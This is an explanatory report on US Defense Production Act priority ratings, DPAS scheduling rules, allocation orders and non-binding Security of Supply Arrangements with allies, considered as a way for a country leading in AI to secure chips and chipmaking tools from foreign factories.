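# Security of supply arrangements and priority allocation among allied defense industries

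## What is production priority, and why would an AI leader need it abroad?

Production priority means that a manufacturer fills one customer's order ahead of others, usually because a government has asked for it on grounds of national defense. In the United States, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the President require firms to accept certain orders and fill them first. That power doesn't extend to factories in allied countries, so the Pentagon has signed Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs) with 18 partner governments to get similar treatment there. Each side agrees to support the other's requests for early delivery, but neither is legally obliged to deliver.

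Governments designed these instruments for defense goods, but they now matter for AI too, because much of the hardware AI needs comes from factories in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. A country that led the world in AI might one day need those factories to fill its orders first.

### Four ways to fill an urgent order

A plant that builds 100 machines a month and has orders for 1,000 is booked for ten months. A government that urgently needs 50 more would normally receive them in month eleven. It has four ways to get them sooner.

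**Priority** moves the government's order to the head of the queue. The plant builds the 50 machines in the next two weeks, and every other customer waits about two weeks longer because total output stays the same. A small urgent order delays the others only slightly. The benefit of priority shrinks as more buyers have it. If 800 of the 1,000 machines on order already had priority, a new priority order would wait eight months instead of ten.

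Under **allocation**, the government decides how the plant's output is divided. It might reserve 60 of each month's 100 machines for defense and 20 for hospitals, and leave the rest to the market. Some customers may then get nothing, however early they ordered. A buyer that wanted 900 of the plant's next 1,000 machines would in effect be asking for an allocation.

**Building more capacity** is the only remedy that reliably raises output, but it is slow. In 2020, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its plan for factories in Arizona. The first reached high-volume production only in late 2024, according to Michigan Public (2025). TSMC has since sped up, building or converting nine factory phases a year in 2025 and 2026, compared with an earlier average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*.

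**Paying more** needs no law and works in any country. A buyer offers a premium to the plant, or to a customer ahead in the queue, in exchange for an earlier slot. Higher prices can also bring idle machinery back into use. But rival bidders may be able to pay just as much, and a higher offer will not persuade a foreign government to lift an export ban.

TSMC's order book resembles the imaginary plant's. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company's chief financial officer reported quarterly revenue of $40.2 billion, up 12 percent from the previous quarter, and attributed part of the rise in profit margins to fuller use of its factories. A plant in that position can accept an urgent order only by delaying another customer's.

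### The American law and the arrangements abroad

The DPA covers most of these remedies at home. Title I contains the priority and allocation powers. Title III allows the President to offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to firms that expand production of critical goods, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). In October 2026, the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 included about $30.4 billion for DPA activities, of which $5.6 billion was for missile and munitions production.

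The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS) is the Commerce Department regulation that implements Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA) for industrial goods. An authorized agency can give a contract a priority rating, making it a "rated order" that an American supplier must normally accept and schedule ahead of unrated work. Other departments run parallel systems for food, energy, health resources and transport, but the DPAS is the broadest and most used. Neither the DPA nor the DPAS has legal authority outside the United States, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Security of Supply Arrangements (SOSAs)* (2021).

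The substitute abroad is a security of supply arrangement (SOSA), a non-binding bilateral agreement normally made between the Pentagon and a partner country's defense ministry. The Pentagon can ask for priority delivery from the partner's firms, and the partner can ask for the same from American ones. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, says partner countries have set up or are setting up codes of conduct. Firms that voluntarily join one promise to make "every reasonable effort" to give priority.

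Whether the DPA applies to a factory therefore depends on where the factory is. It applies to TSMC's plants in Arizona but not to the company's plants in Taiwan.

Congress first passed the DPA during the Korean War so that the armed forces could replenish their supplies quickly, according to Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (2025). The Congressional Research Service dates the earliest SOSA, with the Netherlands, to 1978. That agreement, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1978), is a general memorandum on defense procurement in which each side made its logistic resources available "as required and mutually agreed." The number of SOSAs grew slowly for decades. The Department of Defense's *Industrial Policy* page, archived from 2008, listed only Italy, the United Kingdom, Sweden and the Netherlands, plus Canada, which has a separate memorandum with the Commerce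 Department. By August 2021 there were eight SOSAs. Ten more partners have joined since: Estonia, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Singapore, South Korea and Denmark, which signed in February 2023 according to Defense.info's *Working Allied Defense Supply Stockpiles*.

Most DPA powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has done at least 53 times by the count of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Congress let them lapse for ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in October and November 2025. The second lapse included the government's authority to issue ratings, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The latest extension, part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The bill became law on September 2, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense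 Production Starts* reported. As of early December 2026, the main American priority power will expire in about a week unless Congress renews it again.

### Why AI progress could make production the constraint

"AI leader" here means the country, together with its firms, that has the most capable AI. In late 2026 that usually means the United States, though the size of its lead is open to dispute. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China and a group of advanced economies it calls the "G7+" at parity in AI models, and the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

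An AI leader can copy software almost freely, but every copy needs chips to run on. More chips require more chip factories, which need specialized tools and electricity. As AI takes over design, programming and planning, those steps get faster and cheaper, and making physical things accounts for more of the remaining delay. A leader that wants to stay ahead would first run short of computing hardware. If AI then moved into factories, the shortage would spread to machine tools, motors and construction.

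Some researchers call the later stage an "industrial explosion," a hypothesized period in which AI and robots make physical production grow far faster than it ever has. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) quantifies this idea, assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Such a system could also operate robots, which would be cheap relative to wages. A $30,000 machine that replaces a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of round-the-clock operation.

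Today a country gains little from building factories it can't staff. If it could manufacture automated workers too, it could reinvest most of its output in growth. Binder used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated version of that economy could expand. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, it would double every 20 months.

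The start of such a boom matters more for priority than its eventual speed. Binder expects overall production to take several years to double, because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools for building more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and the prices of physical goods would rise. Plants across the economy would be fully booked. Simple priority works worst in these conditions, because a great many orders would be urgent at once.

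The stakes in that period could be high. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week. They also ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still dominate industry.

This is all a forecast about technology that does not yet exist. Binder does not think current systems are close to AGI, and accepts that regulation would slow deployment. The calculation gives the maximum growth rate of an economy devoted mainly to expansion, so it is better evidence of what is physically possible than of what governments and firms would choose to do. The narrower claim, that chips and the tools to make them limit how much AI a country can run, does not depend on an industrial explosion.

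A US leader would enter such a period with a modest share of the world's manufacturing. *Advanced Manufacturing* (2025), by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts China at nearly 35 percent of global manufacturing output and the United States at around 12 percent. Japan, Germany and South Korea come next, and all three have signed SOSAs.

### Where AI hardware comes from

Advanced logic chips, the processors that train and run AI models, are the most concentrated input. Taiwan has over 78 percent of the global foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, according to *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026). Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and has an interest in stressing the island's importance. Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips is probably higher. According to the data site GlobeChart, a weaker source, Taiwan's TSMC makes over 90 percent of logic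 chips of the 5-nanometer and newer generations.

AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed them data quickly. Three companies make it: South Korea's SK hynix and Samsung, and America's Micron. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Japanese firms are major suppliers of silicon wafers, light-sensitive coatings and several kinds of chipmaking equipment.

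The match between these places and the American network of arrangements is uneven, as the Department of War's list stood in March 2026:

| Input | Main foreign source | SOSA with the United States | Published code of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic chips | Taiwan | No | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Yes | No |
| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands | Yes | Yes |
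| Chip materials and tools | Japan | Yes | No |

The largest gap is at TSMC, the most important supplier, though its new factories in Arizona will narrow it in time. The first makes 4-nanometer chips, and a second should begin volume production of 3-nanometer chips in 2027. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that Arizona will have about 30 percent of the company's capacity at 2 nanometers and beyond once all the announced projects are complete. Even then, most of that capacity will be outside American jurisdiction.

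American buyers have a strong position at TSMC without any government arrangement. A company representative told Michigan Public that 70 percent of its revenue comes from the United States. An American priority order there would therefore mostly push back other American orders, and Washington could settle some of those conflicts directly with the customers at home. No SOSA can help with inputs that come from outside allied territory. Goujon and colleagues rate China as dominant in critical raw materials, for example.

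### Three tests for an order placed abroad

The US government can give a contract a DPA priority rating only if it supports an approved national defense or energy program. Similarly, the SOSAs let the Pentagon request priority only for its own contracts and the subcontracts and orders beneath them. A radar chip for a fighter jet would easily qualify, but it would be much harder for a private company's purchase of processors for a commercial data center to qualify, however important the data center may be to the country's lead in AI.

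An American factory that receives a rated order is legally required to comply. A foreign factory has no such duty under American law, and a code of conduct adds only a voluntary promise. When a firm in a partner country has not joined the code, the Pentagon asks that country's defense ministry to request that the firm join or otherwise support the order. Only the host government can compel the factory to comply, and only if its own law allows it.

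**Will the host government agree?** It may want the same goods for its own forces or industries, or hesitate to help another country pull further ahead. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2021 that non-binding arrangements are more open to breach, including in emergencies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked whether partners would honor SOSAs in a national military crisis. It pointed to the COVID-19 pandemic, when several countries at first restricted exports of medical supplies on which their trading partners depended. A private buyer with enough money can avoid the first two tests by paying for an earlier slot, but it still needs the host government to let the goods leave.

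## How does the United States move an order to the front of the queue?

An American factory that receives a rated order can't charge more than usual and must delay other customers as far as necessary to deliver on time. Willful refusal is a crime. The Pentagon rates about 400,000 orders a year, mostly routine purchases.

Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which appears in the U.S. Code under *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the President require any firm capable of the work to accept a contract and perform it ahead of all others, if the President considers this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." It also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. Employment contracts are exempt, so the government cannot use this power to supply a company with workers.

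### From the President to the purchasing officer

Presidents delegate almost all of their priority and allocation powers. Executive Order 13603, of March 2012, divides these powers among six departments by type of resource. The Defense Department is responsible for water, and four others run parallel systems for food, energy, health resources and transport. The Commerce Department handles everything else, including electronics, machinery and construction materials.

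The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the DPAS. The bureau's training guide for companies, *Introduction to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2024), lists the agencies that may place ratings on their own orders: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for much of the federal government. Other agencies need the bureau's written authorization, as do foreign governments that want a rating on an order placed in the United States.

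An authorized agency can rate an order only if the order supports a program that a senior official has found, in writing, to be necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Officials call this finding a "program determination." The Secretary of Defense makes it for military production, military aid to other countries, space, and the stockpiles that the Pentagon manages. The Secretary of Energy makes it for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security makes it for everything else. In September 2026, President Trump's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of the Interior the same power over energy programs within the Interior Department's purview.

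The finding covers a whole program, so a purchasing officer who needs landing gear for an approved aircraft program can rate the order without a new decision that aircraft matter to national defense. Commerce lists the approved programs in a schedule to the regulation and gives each a short code, such as A1 for aircraft. An AI data center would have to fit one of these programs, or be covered by a new determination, before anyone could rate its equipment.

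The DPA defines "national defense" broadly. The term covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. It applies even when the country is not at war or in an emergency.

Ratings come in two levels. A DO order goes ahead of unrated orders, and a DX order goes ahead of both DO and unrated orders. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense currently approves DX ratings. The Pentagon puts DO ratings on the vast majority of its contracts and reserves DX for very few programs, according to NDIA's summary for manufacturers, *DPA Title I One Pager for Industry*. A DO rating is therefore most useful at a plant with many commercial customers, because nearly every order at a plant that works almost entirely for the Pentagon has the same rating.

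### What the order must contain

A purchase order counts as rated only if it has four elements:

- **A priority rating.** This combines the level with the program code. An order for aircraft parts would carry DO-A1 or DX-A1.
- **A delivery date.** "Immediately" and "as soon as possible" do not count, because a supplier can't build a schedule around them.
- **A signature.** Someone with authority to place rated orders must sign, on paper or electronically, and so certifies that the order follows the regulation.
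- **A certification statement.** It must tell the supplier both that the order is rated for national defense use and that the supplier has to follow the DPAS regulation.

If any element is missing, the supplier should not treat the order as rated and should ask the customer for a complete order. A customer can add a rating to an existing order, but the order has priority only from the day the supplier receives the change. For example, an order placed on April 1 with a rating added on May 1 has priority from May 1.

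### When a supplier must accept, and when it can refuse

Any company physically located in the United States must accept a rated order for something it normally supplies, even if the order interferes with unrated orders it has already accepted. The Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) gives the department's staff the same rule. The company cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order or impose different terms.

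A supplier has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order. A customer responding to a disaster can require an answer within as little as six hours, or twelve if the hazard has not yet occurred. A supplier that rejects an order must give its reasons in writing.

The regulation also requires suppliers to reject delivery dates they can't meet. A plant that can't deliver by June 30, for example, must offer to accept the order for the earliest date it can manage. In calculating that date, it must assume that it will delay any conflicting work that is unrated or lower-rated. Only orders with an equal or higher rating can justify a later date.

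A supplier may refuse a rated order altogether in four situations. The first is when the customer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. The second is when the supplier does not sell the item or perform the service. The third is when the supplier makes the item only for its own use and has sold none for two years, as might be true of a company that builds servers solely for its own data centers. The fourth is when the customer makes the same item itself, unless that customer is the US government.

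A company can refuse rated orders for items it makes only for its own use. If it has sold some of those items within the past two years, however, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity, or the share of its production, that it sold in that period, whichever is greater.

### Scheduling the work

Once a supplier accepts a rated order, it must schedule its production and parts purchases to meet the delivery date. It delays other customers' orders only if they conflict with that date. For example, if a plant has a DO order due on June 3 and a DX order due on July 15, it keeps its existing schedule if it can meet both dates and gives the DX order precedence only if it can't.

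When two orders with equal ratings conflict, the supplier schedules them by required delivery date. An order due on June 3 goes ahead of one due on June 10, even if the supplier received the June 10 order first. If both are due on the same day, the one the supplier received first takes priority. A new order can't displace an equally rated one that the supplier has already accepted under this rule, because the supplier must refuse any delivery date that would interfere with the accepted order.

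A hypothetical example shows how the rules combine. A plant makes 100 circuit boards a month. For June, it has promised 70 to commercial buyers and 30 to customers with DO orders. In May, it receives a DX order for 50 boards, due by the end of June.

Being fully booked does not entitle the plant to refuse the order. It cuts the commercial buyers' share from 70 boards to 20, gives the other 50 to the DX customer, and makes up the commercial shortfall in July or later. The DO customers still receive their 30 boards because the plant can meet every rated delivery date by delaying only unrated work.

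Then a second DX order arrives for 60 boards, also due by the end of June. It has the same rank as the first DX order, which the plant has already accepted and which takes 50 of the 100 boards it can make in June. Even if the plant made nothing for its DO and commercial customers, it would be 10 boards short, so it must refuse the June date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

That date is about three days into July. The plant would give the second DX customer all 50 of June's remaining boards and make the last 10 at the start of the next month. If the customer accepts, June looks like this:

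| June production | DX boards | DO boards | Commercial boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schedule | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| After the first DX order | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| After the second DX order, with its later date | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Priority ratings do not change the plant's output of 100 boards, so the DO customers now wait too, although their orders also serve approved defense programs. The plant must notify them immediately, explain the delay and give a new date. If the second order had been rated DO, it could have claimed only the 20 boards still going to commercial buyers in June.

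A rating on the boards doesn't give the plant priority in buying machines to raise its output, because suppliers need specific permission to use ratings for production equipment, plant improvements or expansion. They also can't use ratings to get more of an item than they need, or to get it earlier than they need it. These limits stop firms from using defense orders to stockpile, but they also mean that prioritizing new capacity requires a separate decision.

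### Passing the rating to suppliers

A circuit board plant can't deliver on time if its suppliers are late, so it must place rated orders for the laminate, connectors and chips it needs, normally with the same rating as its customer's order. Its suppliers do the same with theirs, so the rating continues "throughout the entire supply chain" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020).

The rating also covers packaging, services, and the repairs and supplies the plant needs for the work. If the plant fills the order from stock, it can use a rated order to replace the parts within 90 days, but only at the DO level, even if the original order was DX. For small purchases, it can skip the rating if the parts will arrive on time without it. The guide puts the threshold at $125,000, or half of the government's limit for simplified purchasing if that is higher.

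The Commerce and Defense departments estimate that companies pass down about 400,000 rated orders a year, in addition to the roughly 400,000 that the Pentagon places itself. That is about one order passed down for each original, which seems low when a single aircraft has thousands of parts. The ratio may be low partly because many Pentagon contracts are for simple goods and many small purchases are exempt. Some suppliers may also fail to pass ratings on, but the estimates are too rough to tell.

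Ratings don't apply outside the United States, so the board plant can't pass one on when it orders chips from a factory in Taiwan or South Korea. If that factory needs American parts for the same job, it must ask the Bureau of Industry and Security for written authorization before it can place a rated order with a US supplier.

### When a rating is not enough

Buyers and suppliers sometimes need government help to get an order filled, even when it is rated. Two DX programs may need the same boards, a supplier may misunderstand the rules, or a buyer may need an item that the rules don't normally allow it to rate. The parties can then use Form BIS-999 to request special priorities assistance, in which the government helps them obtain a rating, speed up a delivery or resolve a conflict between orders.

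Officials often need only to find out what the supplier can do. If everyone agrees on a schedule that does not affect other rated orders, Commerce can confirm it in a "letter of understanding." If a buyer lacks the authority to use a rating, Commerce can grant it in a "rating authorization."

Commerce can also issue a directive, an order to deliver an item or take some other action by a certain time. A directive outranks even DX orders unless it provides otherwise. In the board-plant example, Commerce could direct the plant to deliver all 60 of the second DX customer's boards in June. The first DX customer would receive 40 boards instead of 50, and nobody else would receive any. A directive lets the government choose which of two urgent programs will wait. Under the ordinary rules, that depends on the delivery dates and which order arrived first.

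When a shortage affects a whole market, deciding conflicts one at a time may not work. The government can then issue allocation orders, which are reserved for cases of insufficient supply under eCFR's *Allocation Actions*. An allocation order can make firms reserve capacity for rated orders, require or forbid a particular action, or cap the amount of a material that goes to a given use. Firms must comply and cannot charge more or impose worse terms because of the order.

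Congress limited the allocation power because it can reshape civilian markets. Under section 101(b), the President can use the DPA to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without disrupting that market enough to cause "appreciable hardship." President Trump made these findings for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020.

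On July 30, 2026, Trump issued the *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), which covers minerals that firms can recover from scrap. A week later, Commerce used the power to order American sellers of tungsten scrap and "black mass," the shredded remains of lithium-ion batteries, to allocate all their monthly sales to US buyers. The order took effect on August 27 and runs for one year (*BIS restricts exports of black mass tungsten waste and scrap*, 2026). To export, a seller needs permission under the DPAS in addition to any export license.

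The order also applies to some transfers between branches of the same company, according to the trade publication Skillings, so a multinational recycler can't avoid it simply by shipping scrap to its own foreign subsidiary. Allocation under the DPA can therefore work much like an export ban. American officials are using the law to keep scarce goods at home while asking other governments to release theirs.

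### Penalties and protection from lawsuits

A person who willfully violates the DPA's priority rules faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large manufacturer, so companies probably comply more because individuals could go to prison and because they want to keep the government as a customer. Companies must also keep records of rated transactions for at least three years and show them to Commerce officials on demand.

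A commercial buyer whose 50 boards arrive a month late may be entitled to damages under its contract, but the DPA bars claims for damages or penalties that result, directly or indirectly, from following an order issued under the law. Under the liability section of the U.S. Code's *Defense Production* (2023), this protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid.

This protection from liability makes compulsion easier for a company to accept. Without it, a manufacturer could be prosecuted for refusing a rated order and sued for filling it. The protection also leaves the displaced customer to bear the losses from the delay, since the DPAS gives that customer no claim against the supplier. A factory abroad that delays a customer at the Pentagon's request has no comparable protection under the DPAS and would have to rely on its contracts or its own country's law.

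### A power that keeps expiring

The authority to prioritize orders is temporary. When Congress ended the 2025 lapse, it revived the expired powers only until January 30, 2026. In December 2025, it extended them to September 30, 2026, through the annual defense authorization act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap then moved the expiration date to December 11. Congress has now renewed the powers three times in less than a year, while earlier Congresses often renewed them for five or six years at a time.

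The annual defense act is an obvious place for the next extension, since it included the renewals of 2018 and December 2025. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to use the same act to renew a cybersecurity law that also expires on December 11.

Parts of the system would survive a lapse in the DPA. The liability shield has no expiry date, so a company would keep its protection for deliveries it delayed under earlier ratings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) noted in a request for public comments that the DPAS also rests partly on the Selective Service Act, best known for the military draft. That law allows compulsory orders for the armed forces' own use, so it could support some military ratings during a lapse. It is a much narrower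 basis than the DPA, whose definition of national defense extends to energy, infrastructure and disaster relief.

The President's authority over energy supplies would also survive if the rest of the DPA expired, because a 1975 law preserves it. Section 101(c) allows the government to prioritize or allocate materials, equipment and services to "maximize domestic energy supplies." The President must first find that these goods or services are scarce, critical and essential to energy supply, and that the energy work could not reasonably go ahead without this authority.

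The administration has been giving more departments access to the energy power. Executive Order 13603 originally assigned it to the Secretary of Commerce, but the Secretary of Energy decided whether the supplies were critical and essential. In March 2026, President Trump allowed the Secretary of Energy to use the power independently, and in September he extended it to the Secretary of the Interior. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), scheduled for publication on December 4, sets out that department's procedures, which it largely copied from the Energy Department's. Power plants and transmission lines therefore have a more durable claim to American priority than chip factories.

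Short extensions matter more for a contract that will take three years to fill than for one that a supplier will fill next month. A company deciding whether to reorganize a production line around rated work can't know whether the government will still be able to issue ratings when the line is ready. The Pentagon also can't promise partner governments that it will be able to prioritize their orders next year.

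### Would Congress limit ratings to emergencies?

A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026. It had no companion bill in the Senate as of mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Service's analysts read the bill as allowing the President to use Title I's priority powers only to address a national emergency that the President has declared, a natural disaster under federal disaster law, or a public health emergency. This would drastically change a system that mostly handles routine purchasing. The Pentagon would have to connect each rating for aircraft parts or radios to a declared emergency, or find one emergency broad enough to cover them all.

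The bill's wording suggests a narrower effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) adds the emergency condition to section 101(b), which restricts control over the general distribution of materials in the civilian market. It adds no such condition to section 101(a), which provides the basic power to rate orders. A Pentagon order for 50 circuit boards delays some commercial buyers, but it doesn't control the general distribution of circuit boards.

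Current practice supports this narrower reading. The Service also treats the existing scarcity findings in section 101(b) as required for all uses of Title I. That is hard to reconcile with 400,000 ratings a year, and the Interior Department's new rule mentions those findings only in connection with controlling the civilian market. If agencies and courts kept to that distinction, routine ratings would continue under H.R. 7688, and the emergency condition would affect measures such as the scrap order. Congress could remove the doubt by stating that routine ratings are exempt.

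The condition might not be much of an obstacle even where it did apply, because Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. The Interior Department still justifies its rule by citing the energy emergency that Trump declared almost two years ago, in January 2025.

Other parts of the bill would have more certain effects. Controls on the civilian market would be limited to one year, plus one extension of up to 180 days. The President would have to consider a priority order "necessary" for national defense, while current law also accepts "appropriate." The maximum fine for breaking the priority rules would rise to $100,000. Agencies could waive regulations to speed up purchases of critical technologies, and a new subcommittee would study emerging technologies, including AI and semiconductors.

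### Cooperation among munitions makers

Ratings apply to individual orders, so they are less useful when several competing manufacturers depend on the same scarce part and need to plan production together. But if two missile companies agreed between themselves how to divide a supplier's rocket motors, they could be breaking antitrust law.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a "voluntary agreement" under which competitors share information and coordinate production, with a legal defense against antitrust claims. The President must first find that conditions exist that may threaten the national defense or its preparedness programs.

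Trump made that finding on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The finding made agreements among munitions firms possible, but the firms still have to negotiate them and none has to join. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used such agreements during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate how makers and distributors of medical supplies shared information. Section 708 has no expiry date, so munitions firms could keep cooperating under it even if the power to issue ratings lapsed on December 11.

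## What does a Security of Supply Arrangement commit each side to?

A Security of Supply Arrangement (SOSA) commits each defense ministry to try to help the other, but its effect on a factory depends on the factory's country. If the US government approves a partner's request, the partner's purchase in the United States can become a rated order. When the Pentagon asks for the same treatment abroad, the partner's ministry passes the request to the firm, which can refuse.

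### What the ministries agree to

The US and Japanese defense chiefs signed their arrangement in January 2023. The signed copies are in English, but Japan's Ministry of Defense has published a provisional Japanese translation, *日本国防衛省とアメリカ合衆国国防省との間の防衛装備品等の供給の安定化に係る取決め*. In the preamble, the ministries declare that they do not intend the arrangement to be legally binding under international law. They could have chosen a stronger form, since the same announcement, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, also covered a "legally binding" memorandum on joint research and development.

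Japan's defense ministry and the Pentagon make unequal promises. The ministry will make its best efforts to have registered Japanese firms do everything they can to prioritize Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon will arrange for the ministry and its contractors to use American priority ratings, and American firms must then follow the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS).

The arrangement is meant for urgent and critical defense needs. The ministries did not design it to make up for inadequate supply, and it does not replace normal contracting. It excludes commercial products that are generally available in the supplier's country, so it would cover a custom-built radar part but not a laptop sold to the public in Tokyo. It also excludes construction services and materials supplied under construction contracts.

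Each ministry also has the final say over its own priorities, and the other has to respect that decision. If Japanese and American forces needed the same radar part in the same month, Japan's ministry could put its own order first without breaking the arrangement. In a regional war, both countries would probably run short of the same things at once.

The arrangement creates no fund to pay for early deliveries. Each ministry acts within its existing budget, and neither intends to place the cost on industry, so the customer that wants the goods sooner normally has to pay any compensation. The ministries also do not intend to disrupt firms' contracts with other customers. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the arrangement, because a fully booked factory can't move one order forward without moving another back.

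The ministries settle disagreements, including those about whose order should come first, only by consulting each other, without a court or arbitrator. Either ministry can end the arrangement by written notice. The two must then consult immediately, and if they can't reach a satisfactory agreement, the arrangement ends six months after the notice. A factory that needs a year to fill an order could still be working on it then. The ministries can't exchange classified information under the arrangement, so an official may need another channel to explain why an order is urgent.

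Other partners have signed similar terms. Hasik (2021), in *The Security of Defense Trade with Allies*, studied the nine arrangements then in force, including a separate memorandum with Canada. In all nine, the signatories exclude generally available commercial items and declare that the text is not binding under international law. European ministries mostly promise to use their "good offices" or "best efforts" with firms that have already joined a code of conduct.

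Most of these arrangements are between ministries or departments, but the Dutch and Swedish ones are between governments. In the Government of Sweden's *Amendment Number 2 to the Memorandum of Understanding*, both governments described an arrangement on security of supply as in their national interest. Signing at the government level did not make the promises enforceable. Newer partners have not obtained firmer commitments. The Department of Defense's *DOD, Estonian MOD Enter Into Security of Supply Arrangement* and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *DOD, Singapore Ministry of Defence Enter Into Security of Supply Arrangement* (2023) both use the word "non-binding."

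### How a partner gets priority in the United States

Suppose Japan's ministry wants to buy 30 radar circuit boards from the American plant in the previous section's example. The procedure is in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Military assistance programs with other nations and international organizations*.

Because Japan's forces will use the radar, the Japanese government must first sponsor the request. The request then goes to the official who leads Defense Production Act (DPA) Title I work in the Pentagon's office for industrial base policy. The Pentagon forwards any request it endorses to the Commerce Department, which can authorize a rating. A Japanese company that needed the boards for an American missile would apply through the US representative who administers the missile contract.

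Suppose Commerce grants a DO rating, the lower of the two levels. The plant makes 100 boards a month, and for June it already owes 50 to a DX customer and 30 to DO customers. The Japanese order can take the 20 boards that would have gone to commercial buyers. The plant can't supply the other 10 until July, so it must offer to complete the order a few days into that month.

The partner has no right to the rating. The order must support an approved program, and either American agency can turn the request down. But once Commerce grants a rating, the partner's order has the same legal force in an American factory as a Pentagon order with the same rating.

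Under the regulation, any person in a foreign nation other than Canada can use this route, whether or not that nation has a SOSA. SOSA partners follow the same steps as other applicants. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2021 that the DPAS gives SOSA countries special preferences. The steps themselves include no such preferences, so these countries probably benefit from easier access to officials and a better chance of endorsement.

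A SOSA therefore changes more for the Pentagon buying abroad than for a partner buying in the United States. Without one, the Pentagon has no agreed contact, no procedure and no group of firms that have volunteered to help.

### How the Pentagon asks for priority abroad

The board plant has a supply problem of its own. Each board needs a connector that a Japanese factory makes to a military specification, and the plant must have 50 of them for its DX order. The factory makes 200 connectors a month of various types and has promised all of June's output to a robot maker. The plant can't pass its rating on to a foreign factory, so it can only seek what the regulation terms "informal assistance":

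1. The plant contacts the Pentagon office that also handles requests from partners.
2. The Pentagon sends the request to the equipment policy department of Japan's defense acquisition agency, the contact point that the two ministries chose.
3. If the factory has joined the code of conduct, the Japanese department decides whether to approve the contract for treatment under the code. It then asks the factory to deliver earlier.
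4. The factory can agree, ask for compensation, or refuse.
5. If it refuses, the ministry investigates. The Pentagon can supply details of its request, and the factory can respond orally or in writing.

If the factory agrees, the board plant receives its 50 connectors in June, and the robot maker gets 150 instead of 200 and waits about a week longer for the other 50. If the robot maker's contract entitles it to $40,000 for late delivery, the factory can ask the American side to cover that sum and can decline the priority request if nobody agrees to pay.

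Whatever the investigation finds, the arrangement gives nobody the power to fine the factory or order it to ship. If the ministry finds that the factory complied with the code, the factory remains a member, and the two ministries may keep looking for a solution. If the ministry finds a breach, it asks the factory to correct the problem and informs the Pentagon. A factory that still won't cooperate may lose its membership, temporarily or permanently.

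Even these steps apply only to companies that have joined the code. If the connector factory has not, the ministry can only ask it to join or to help anyway. If the factory declines both requests, the procedure ends, because there is no breach to investigate and no membership to withdraw.

This gap is serious because a priority request is most useful when a company has plenty of commercial work to delay, and such a company has the least reason to join a defense code. The Swedish steelmaker SSAB, for example, had not joined Sweden's code when the Pentagon needed its armor plate during the Iraq war. According to Hasik, it stayed out because it was not primarily a defense contractor.

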